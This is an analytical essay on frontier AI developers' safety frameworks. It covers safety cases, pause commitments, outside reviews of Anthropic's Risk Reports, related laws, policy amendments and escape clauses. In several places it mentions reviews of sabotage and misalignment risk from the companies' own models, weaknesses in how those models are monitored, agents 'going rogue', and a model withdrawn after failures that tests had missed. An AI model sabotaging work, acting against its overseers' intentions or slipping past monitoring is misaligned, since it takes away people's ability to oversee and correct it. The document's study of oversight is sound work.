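The model for this is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough, and took "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. "Sufficiently minimize" therefore still leaves the required result open, but the company has to explain in writing why it thinks it has reached that result, and someone has to try to prove it wrong.

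Writing the argument down can change behaviour even if nobody outside reads it. When Anthropic brought in its third level of safeguards, it wrote a report explaining why it met the requirements. Karnofsky found that gathering the information exposed the weakest points. Later, when colleagues proposed loosening a filter, people often objected that they would have to explain the change in the next update, so the report discouraged careless changes without forbidding any.

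A company can keep every step of a process and still lose its benefit, because the process depends on the people in it. A dissent report, for example, is useful only if its writer feels free to be blunt. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff, where Wang had helped lead work on safety cases. They were concerned that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Their account is not neutral, since they are parties to the dispute, but a drafter can guard against the problem they describe. The clause could let whoever writes the dissent report go directly to the board, and could require the company to give a written reason if it removes that person within a year.

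### A pause or a public goal

A safeguard requirement also needs to say what happens while the safeguard isn't ready. Traditionally, the developer promises to pause. Anthropic's third policy dropped that promise and relies instead on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for reducing risk. The goals aren't binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them.

A promised pause gives the company a reason to build the safeguard early and holds back the dangerous model if the safeguard is late. It also addresses the time-inconsistency problem.

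Karnofsky's first argument against committing to pause alone is about competition. If one careful company stops, others not far behind may treat the pause as an opportunity, and the public gains little. He also thinks governments would see a company that stopped on ambiguous evidence as alarmist. He accepts that a lone pause might someday be right, but he doesn't think anyone can specify the circumstances in advance.

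He expects the Roadmap to keep most of the motivating effect. In his experience, a declared goal with the leadership behind it motivated staff more than the threat of a pause did. Invented figures show how this could be true. Suppose a pause would do the company 200 units of harm, but staff think there is only a 5 per cent chance of one. The expected harm is then 10 units. If missing a public goal does 15 units of harm through embarrassment and poor performance reviews, and staff are 90 per cent sure of that, the expected harm is 13.5 units. The milder consequence is therefore the stronger incentive unless staff put the chance of a pause above about 7 per cent.

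The Roadmap doesn't serve the pause's other purpose, because a developer that misses a goal can keep training and releasing models. Massachusetts law similarly doesn't make factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals carry out their plans to use less, but it at least requires them to make the plans. Anthropic chooses its own goals, so it can score well by choosing easy ones, and Karnofsky concedes that the policy's text doesn't require a Roadmap to be good. He hopes outsiders will push standards up by comparing companies' Roadmaps, but says he can't be confident that the goals will drive the work as strongly as he hopes.

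Karnofsky doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI's record in 2026 is partial evidence against him. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, kept its largest planned run on hold, and stopped again in September. In July it had also withdrawn a long-running model from internal use after the model failed in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. But the longer pauses followed embarrassing incidents, so it is hard to say how much the framework contributed. The pauses also lasted only days or weeks, far short of the years Karnofsky thought the higher safety levels would take.

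The length of a pause depends largely on the condition for ending it, so a drafter should write that condition at the same time as the trigger. In OpenAI's August pause, the condition for individual jobs was fairly clear. They could resume once they had moved to the more secure environments and met the new requirements. The largest run had to wait until smaller experiments had produced more evidence of alignment, but OpenAI did not say how much would be enough.

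## Letting outsiders check a judgment

When a developer decides that a model has not reached a trigger, or that its safeguards are good enough, an outsider may want to know whether the company followed its procedure, whether the evidence was as the company described it, and whether the conclusion was reasonable. A company can pass one of these checks and fail another. In 2024, Anthropic failed on procedure when it ran evaluations late, and on evidence when it used weak testing methods.

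| What the outsider asks | If the promise is a rule | If the promise is a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its procedure? | Dates and test records settle it | Only fixed steps, such as a deadline or a named approver, give an answer |
| Was the evidence as described? | Anyone can rerun a public test on a released model | The outsider needs the company's records, and often its unreleased models |
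| Was the conclusion reasonable? | The number decides each case, so an outsider can only ask whether the company chose it well | Outsiders can argue about it if the company publishes its reasons |

By this comparison, outsiders can check rules much more easily than standards. The best evidence that they can check standards too comes from nursing homes, though many drafters conclude that outsiders can check only rules.

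### What nursing-home inspectors agreed on

John and Valerie Braithwaite's *The Politics of Legalism* (1995) compared nursing-home inspection in the United States and Australia. American inspectors applied more than 500 federal rules, plus state rules. Australian inspectors applied 31 broad standards about residents' lives, including one requiring a homelike environment. Most lawyers would expect inspectors to disagree more about what is homelike than about hundreds of specific requirements.

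The Australian inspectors were very consistent. In a test covering 50 homes, a second rater independent of the government team scored the same standards, and the two sets of total scores had a correlation above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The Braithwaites judged American inspection less reliable, but they relied largely on observing inspectors at work and had no matching test. The evidence for a difference between the countries is therefore weaker than the evidence that Australian inspectors were consistent.

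They explained the difference mainly by the number of rules. Nobody can check 500 requirements in one visit, so each inspector concentrates on some and neglects the rest. As an invented example, suppose two inspectors each check 100 of the 500 rules, chosen at random. They will have about 20 rules in common. If the home breaks 25 rules, each inspector will find about five violations, and on average only one will be on both lists, although neither has made a mistake. The long list also gives inspectors more discretion, because they can choose which violations to look for and record.

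Australian nursing home inspectors could cover all 31 standards on every visit. A word like "homelike" didn't specify which fact to record, so they talked to residents and staff, compared what they had heard, and discussed their ratings with the home's managers. These conversations made their judgments more consistent.

### Companies that rate themselves

As in the study, inspectors would probably check an AI developer's framework unevenly if it replaced "appropriate security" with 500 named controls. A drafter who wants reliable checks should keep the list short enough for an inspector to finish.

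But the Australian raters had advantages that outsiders assessing AI developers lack. They could enter the homes and speak to the residents. They had visited many homes, so they shared a sense of what was normal. They also gained nothing from a good rating. A developer's staff mostly assess their own employer's models, and very few people have seen the internal evidence of more than one company.

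The correlation also wouldn't reveal whether a company consistently rates its own models as too safe, which is the fault that matters most in self-rating. If its staff rated every model ten points safer than an independent team did, the two sets of ratings could still have a correlation of exactly 1, because adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the correlation.

Total scores also hide disagreements that would matter for a trigger. Suppose two raters each misjudge a standard 10 per cent of the time, independently. They will disagree on about 18 per cent of standards (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), or five or six out of 31, but their totals may be close because some errors cancel out. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is a single judgment, so errors can't cancel out, and the same raters would disagree on about 18 per cent of models.

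The study shows that experienced people with access and no stake in the outcome can reliably check compliance with a broad standard. Developers have started to meet some of these conditions, mostly by publishing their reasons and giving reviewers access.

### Published reasons and named approvers

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in April commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones the company thinks pose significant further risks. Anthropic has to present its evidence of what the models can do, describe its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Williams and Freund noted that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

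The policy also requires Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, to approve each report. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must approve the report too. Because the policy names the approvers, they can't later blame a committee, but all of them have duties to the company whose launch is at stake.

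Each report must also explain where Anthropic departed from the safeguards described in earlier reports. This may be the most useful requirement. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reported that the August Risk Report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters and downgraded Anthropic's February verdict. An outsider could have followed every step of the February report's reasoning without suspecting the gap. Publishing the reasoning lets people check the argument, but they still depend on the company for the facts.

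Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its list of public goals, has the same limitation. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological filters that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic kept the original wording online, so anyone can check that it didn't change the goal to fit the result. But the test was whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and Anthropic made that comparison itself.

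Employees are a partial substitute for outside inspectors. Under the policy, staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted Risk Reports, and they can report a suspected breach anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. They have access that outsiders lack, but most also have a stake in the company's success.

### When outside review is compulsory

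Anthropic's April policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report meets the redaction condition.

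When both conditions hold, the reviewer receives the report with almost nothing removed and has 30 days to comment publicly. The reviewer assesses whether the information was sufficient, how strong the reasoning was and whether the redactions were justified. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. A separate third-party review, about once a year, covers only procedure.

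Williams and Freund criticised the conditions for outside review as narrow. Anthropic replied that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. Williams and Freund answered that a commitment to work with such organisations would encourage people to set them up. Another weakness is that the company decides whether a model is highly capable, the judgment an outsider would most want to check. A company that wrongly concludes that its model falls short escapes the review that might have caught the error.

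Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold.

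On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus, in which Anthropic based the finding on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a company and the other is about a model.

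The April wording of Anthropic's policy makes review compulsory when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If the company has crossed it but no single model has, a literal reader could conclude that no review is due. Anthropic has since amended the policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026) of August lists changes to the research threshold, redactions and the review of Risk Reports. A drafter can avoid such a gap by requiring review on a fixed schedule, such as every second report, and by letting the reviewer decide whether the redactions matter.

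### What METR found

Anthropic has invited more review than these conditions require, beginning in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the risk of sabotage by the company's own models and was published with one review by colleagues and another by METR. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), evaluators read an unredacted report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found that it mostly represented the evidence clearly.

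A review that METR published in May shows why outsiders should judge the evidence and the conclusion separately. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The sample was also small and the answer options coarse, so the survey was little evidence either way. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. If METR had published only its verdict, readers would not have learned about the problems with Anthropic's evidence.

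METR reached a similar split verdict in October on the danger that Anthropic's models might act against people's intentions in high-stakes work. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They gave more weight to the limits of the models' abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This kind of agreement becomes outdated quickly, because a finding that relies on what models can't do weakens with each more capable release.

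This review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed some minor wording in response to its comments but no conclusions. Even so, examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

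Anthropic has since improved the terms. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the six team members can use internal tools on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk staff, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, which later proved important.

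### Access without evidence

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, or roughly half a person-year. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

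METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate from Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

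Even if these figures are all correct, they don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The April policy compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, not with the historical pace. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7, which is less than double. Compared with the historical pace, the multiple would be 2. Eleven weeks of access produced much better evidence, but the answer still depends on which baseline the assessor uses.

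Outsiders can't check most of the key evidence behind METR's estimates because Anthropic redacted it, saying the material could help other developers speed up. That is a sound safety reason, since publishing a way to accelerate AI research would probably accelerate it elsewhere. But the redaction also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and readers who can't see the material can't tell how much each reason contributed.

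METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, and some accepted a great deal on that basis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report had led many people to expect faster progress.

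Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. METR studied the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The difference may be partly due to the subject. A company can describe how it monitors its agents without revealing much of value to competitors, whereas evidence about research speed tends to consist of trade secrets.

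In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Cotra wrote that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove cleanly, so outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence. If evaluators publish only verdicts, readers can't tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, and companies can choose the friendly evaluators. Cotra conceded that evaluators can't publish everything. METR published an appendix on its methods with its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but not the prompts it had used.

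Cotra's argument matters for standards because one assessor's judgment can serve as a precedent for the next only if the reasons are public. A drafter can require the reviewer to publish at least the main findings, the evidence behind each, and a list of the findings readers have to take on trust.

### What the law adds

Three legal regimes now apply to safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a company can sign it to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding.

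| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| The framework | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it and comply with it | Write it, carry it out and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Changes | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Similar to California | Send updates to the AI Office within five business days |
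| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The duty to comply with one's own framework lets an attorney general enforce a voluntary promise, which mostly helps with questions of procedure. If a company promises to run a test every six months and doesn't, the state can enforce the promise without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

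California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that redacts its published documents must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so the state may later be able to compare the two. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models.

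None of this gives a court a test for when a conclusion is reasonable. The good-faith exception protects an honest opinion that a model is safe, even if most experts would disagree. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it uses third parties, not to let reviewers in. The EU code goes further and expects independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions such as when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a future law with five elements, one of which is embedded evaluators like those Anthropic has accepted from METR.

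### Does liability reward vague drafting?

A company that is legally bound by its own commitments has a reason to word them vaguely, because a breach is then harder to prove. Suppose a company expects to fall short on testing for one model in five, and the fine for a proven lapse is $1 million. Suppose also that the state could prove a lapse 90 per cent of the time if the company had promised 200 hours of tests, but only 10 per cent of the time if it had promised "thorough" tests. The expected fine per model is then $180,000 for the precise promise and $20,000 for the vague one.

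The difference of $160,000 is only about 0.03 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue at which California's heaviest duties begin. A fine this small is unlikely to affect how companies draft their commitments. Lawyers would worry more about the cost of an investigation, bad publicity, and private plaintiffs who could use a proven violation in their own cases. All of these are worse for a company that made a precise promise. The EU's fines are high enough to affect drafting by themselves.

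Vague wording only partly protects a company. Courts regularly interpret terms such as "best efforts" and "reasonable", and a judge who ordered a company to hand over its records could hold it to "thorough" too. The EU code's measurable risk tiers also limit vagueness. California requires a framework to cover a list of subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security and internal governance, but lets the company decide how precisely to cover them.

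Liability may have led Anthropic to disclose more in its prospectus. US securities law penalises companies that mislead investors, whether by false statement or by omission. In its August Risk Report, written for the public, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than double. It later told investors that it "may imminently meet" its research threshold, and then that it had met it. The evidence had changed in the meantime, so the law may not explain the difference. Still, a company liable only for broken promises has a reason to promise less, and making it liable for omissions gives it a reason to disclose bad news.

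Companies have also responded to the laws by writing separate documents. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties, and states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it will address elsewhere any legal requirements that go beyond the policy. OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. Company policies and laws can also define the same term differently. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls its plain meaning, such as existential threats, while California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

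If a company keeps its voluntary commitments separate from its legally required ones, it can set more ambitious voluntary goals, because missing them is less likely to be an offence. Anthropic's lawyers might never have approved a public list of goals the company might miss if every miss could lead to a fine. But voluntary commitments are harder to enforce, as with the extra practices in OpenAI's framework, and a company could move a promise from the legal document to the voluntary one without changing its wording. California's ban on misleading statements still covers some of the voluntary document, because it applies to a company's statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever they appear.

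A drafter who keeps two documents should therefore mark which promises in the voluntary one also appear in the legal one. The fixed steps, such as test dates, named approvers, reviewers' access and the duty to publish reasons, best suit the legal document. A company can keep these promises whatever its models do, so it risks little by writing them precisely. They also give outsiders most of what they need to check the judgments the company leaves open.

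## Writing the revision clause and judging a revision

Even fixed steps sometimes need changing, as Anthropic found when it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. A company that has made a precise promise has to make such changes in public. If its policy requires a pause once a model scores 50 per cent on a named test, and the test proves too easy, the company can avoid pausing only by amending the text or breaking its promise, and outsiders can see both. But a policy that requires a pause once a model is "dangerously capable" lets the company change its private view of what counts as dangerous without amending the text.

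Frequent amendment is therefore only weak evidence of bad faith, and an unchanged text is only weak evidence that a company has kept its word. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of sincere companies with precise policies amend them within two years because the rules go out of date, and that 90 per cent of self-serving ones do. A reader who starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be sincere or self-serving, and learns that it has amended its policy, should raise the probability that it is self-serving only from 50 to 53 per cent. The details of an amendment can be stronger evidence. If 5 per cent of sincere companies and 30 per cent of self-serving ones loosen a requirement just before they have to meet it, a reader who learns that the company did this should raise the probability to 86 per cent.

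### Changes that leave the text alone

Anthropic has disclosed a small example of reinterpretation. Its 2023 policy specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. During the first year, staff replaced them with tasks they thought were better, without amending the policy. Anthropic later conceded that an ambiguous passage might have required an amendment. The new tasks may well have been an improvement, but outsiders learned of the change only because the company reviewed its own compliance and published the results.

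The October 2024 revision made changes like this routine. The first version fixed its tests in advance, so the Board of Directors had to approve new ones. Anthropic found this impractical because its most accurate tests changed so often, and replaced the fixed tests with a duty to make an "affirmative case" that a model is well short of each threshold. Staff can now change the tests without a Board vote or an entry in the changelog. This may improve the testing, but anyone who wants to know what changed has to compare the summaries Anthropic publishes with each model.

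Someone also has to decide what an unclear passage means. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gave that power to the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, and said the company would aim to clarify the ambiguity in its next update. Such clarifications are valuable because they turn private interpretations into amendments that people can read. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the officer's power to interpret the policy but leaves out the aim of clarifying ambiguities in the next update.

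### Eight amendments

Anthropic amended its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times within about four and a half months. The table lists the main changes and whether each tightened or loosened the constraints on the company.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer testing interval, no fixed tests; new threshold for AI research | Mixed |
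| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security requirement covers fewer insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause alone; new Risk Reports and Roadmap | Looser on pauses, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; company says it may still choose to pause | Mostly clarification |
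| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside review and must approve reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Hard to tell from the changelog |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower research threshold; fewer staff see fully unredacted reports; company must disclose each redaction | Mixed |

Anyone who only counted amendments would treat version 3.2, which gave the Trust more power, the same as version 2.2, which relaxed a security requirement.

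The company's own summaries can also mislead. Anthropic's website described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned a new commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The policy's changelog explains that this replaced an older commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time the company had models at the current one. Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change, that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, but its website didn't mention the older commitment.

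Version 3.4 weakened one of the checks on Anthropic's judgment. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance could read the unredacted Risk Reports. Now Anthropic has to show them to at least 200 employees, and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for the change. A fixed minimum covers a smaller share of the staff as the company grows, so a drafter might prefer a percentage.

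### The insider footnote

The May 2025 amendment changed one footnote. Anthropic's third safety level required strong protection against the theft of model weights, including theft by the company's own employees. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), the footnote committed Anthropic to controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 committed it to controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated insiders.

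Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as an employee who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The requirement therefore stopped covering the people who could most easily steal the weights, regardless of their skill.

Anthropic's reasons depended on how a theft might cause harm. The third level applied because a model might help many amateurs build weapons, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make that happen. It also argued that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much. This is a fair point about probability, but a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a copy without filters.

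Anthropic first brought in the third level eight days after the amendment. Its staff had disagreed about whether the level covered colleagues with authorised access. The timing looks bad, but a sincere company might well discover such an ambiguity only when its staff start checking whether they comply.

Anthropic could have avoided the amendment by reinterpreting the old footnote. If 30 of 1,000 employees could access the weights, controls that stopped the other 970 would arguably deal with "most insider risk". The officer in charge could have adopted that reading privately, without changing the text. Instead, Anthropic published the looser wording with a marked-up comparison and its reasons, so critics could quote exactly what it had given up.

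### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has had more trouble with its threshold for AI research. Version 2.1 defined "dramatic acceleration" as two years of growth in effective compute within one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, combining growth of 4.2-fold in computing power, 2.8-fold in algorithms and 3-fold in improvements made after training. Two years of growth at that rate would be 35², or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

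Version 3.0 kept the idea of two years in one but dropped the figure. Readers then asked whether this meant doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified progress. Version 3.1 also compared the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.

In July, version 3.4 addressed a case that was awkward under the April wording. Suppose that progress would have slowed from 10 units a year to 5 without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. The April wording suggests that the company has crossed the threshold, because AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. Under the July wording it has not, because the overall pace is constant. Anthropic argued that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend gives no particular reason to expect one. But AI contributes as much here as it would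 if the pace had doubled from 5 to 10. If whatever was slowing the other sources of progress went away, the pace could rise quickly.

The July amendment took effect a week before 15 July, the date for which Anthropic's August Risk Report assessed its models. Anthropic listed the new threshold among the policy changes at the start of the report. METR thought the models might have crossed the threshold by then, so the exact wording may have mattered a lot. Drafters usually find the faults in a definition when they have to apply it, so the amendment doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted a particular answer. For the same reason, the changes that most need scrutiny will often come just before a decision.

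### OpenAI's quieter record

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The rewrite dropped persuasion from the list of tracked dangers and reduced the four risk levels to two, High and Critical. With one rewrite in more than two years, OpenAI's record looks steadier than Anthropic's.

But OpenAI also had to interpret its own wording in that time, as it did when it decided that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need protections against misalignment, and again when it loosely paraphrased the Critical definition in its finding on Astra. The first interpretation favoured a release and the second favoured caution, and a count of amendments would include neither.

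In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. OpenAI published rules for training runs in September and described fuller arrangements in November, both in documents separate from its framework. This is another way a company's commitments can change while a given text stays the same. The additions made OpenAI's rules stricter, but a reader who follows only the framework would miss them, along with any later decision to drop them. A drafter can prevent this by listing in the framework every document that adds to it and applying the revision clause to all of them.

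### What an escape clause costs

A company can also depart from a promise without rewriting it, if the policy has an escape clause. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), by the economist Susanne Lohmann, explains why such a clause can be better than both a strict rule and full discretion. In the paper's model, a government hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but it can overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed loss. In normal times, that loss is larger than what the government would gain by overruling the banker. After a severe shock the gain would be larger, and the banker, knowing this, gives way just enough that the government has no reason to step in.

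Suppose that breaking a promise to hold back a model would be worth 10 to a company in an ordinary month and 50 in an emergency, for example if the model could help stop an attack. If the company has to pay 20 to break the promise, it will keep it in the ordinary month and break it in the emergency. With no cost it would break the promise both times, and with a cost of 100 it would never break it.

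The cost of using the escape clause works only if the company has no less costly way out of the commitment. If amending the policy costs 5, for a Board meeting and some criticism, the company will amend it whenever it gains more than 5, and nobody will use the escape clause. Delaying amendments that loosen the policy can correct this. If such an amendment takes effect after 26 weeks and each week of waiting costs the company 1, amending costs 31. The escape clause then costs less in an emergency, and a company with a lasting objection to a rule can still amend it.

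Anthropic has written two escape clauses. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The clause in versions 2.1 and 2.2 applied if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards, which is much more likely. OpenAI added a similar clause about rivals when it rewrote its policy in 2025.

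| Clause | When the company may depart | What it must do | What limit remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency | Consult governments and publish its case as far as possible | None stated |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A rival has reached, or will soon reach, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate | None stated |
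| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, announce the change, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk | Safeguards must still be stronger than the rival's |

Anthropic's second clause is easier to satisfy than its first, because an ordinary competitor can meet the condition. But to use it, the company has to admit that its own models are part of a dangerous situation, which few companies would want to do. OpenAI's clause is the only one that sets a minimum, but that minimum depends on the rival's safeguards, so even a weak filter meets it if the rival has none.

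### Why Anthropic amended instead

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 because it expected to face careless rivals, the situation its escape clause covered. It did not invoke the clause, partly because the clause's condition had not been met. Anthropic wrote in version 3.1 that a race in which responsible developers pause while others continue "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

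Invoking the clause would also have required a much bolder statement about risk. METR's 2023 introduction to policies of this kind advised any company that kept going in such a race to tell its staff, its board and governments that its own development was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, now thinks this advice overestimated how clearly tests would show danger. A company with ambiguous test results can't convincingly say that its development is unsafe.

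Invoking it also would not have solved the problems that Karnofsky saw in the higher safety levels, since the levels would have stayed in the policy. Lohmann's model suggests a less flattering reason for amending the policy instead. An amendment needed only Board approval after consultation with the Trust, and no admission about the danger of Anthropic's models. The amendment drew a lot of public criticism, but it was still an easier and more permanent way out.

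Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to meet its safeguards unless it could show that a rival was being reckless. Version 3.1 commits it to delay a highly capable model in two main situations, when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, or "strong evidence" that every competitor that does can make a strong case for safety. Companies rarely know this much about each other. Without the evidence, Anthropic had to meet its safeguards under version 2.2 but is free to decide under version 3.1. Anthropic said it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations, but did not commit to doing so.

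### The dispute over version 3.0

Karnofsky argues that a rigid promise helps only if its drafter foresaw the future correctly. If not, the promise makes it harder to do the right thing. Safety staff spend their time on compliance, other staff satisfy the letter of requirements they think are pointless, and people come to resent safety work. He wants outsiders to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that it is good or bad. If people treat every loosening as dishonourable, he argues, companies will promise less. He says he would have argued for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected that reaction.

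He also says that such policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that lawmakers could adopt, and build agreement about the risks, and that a pause by one company was never a main purpose. A policy can serve those three purposes even if a company that falls short is only embarrassed.

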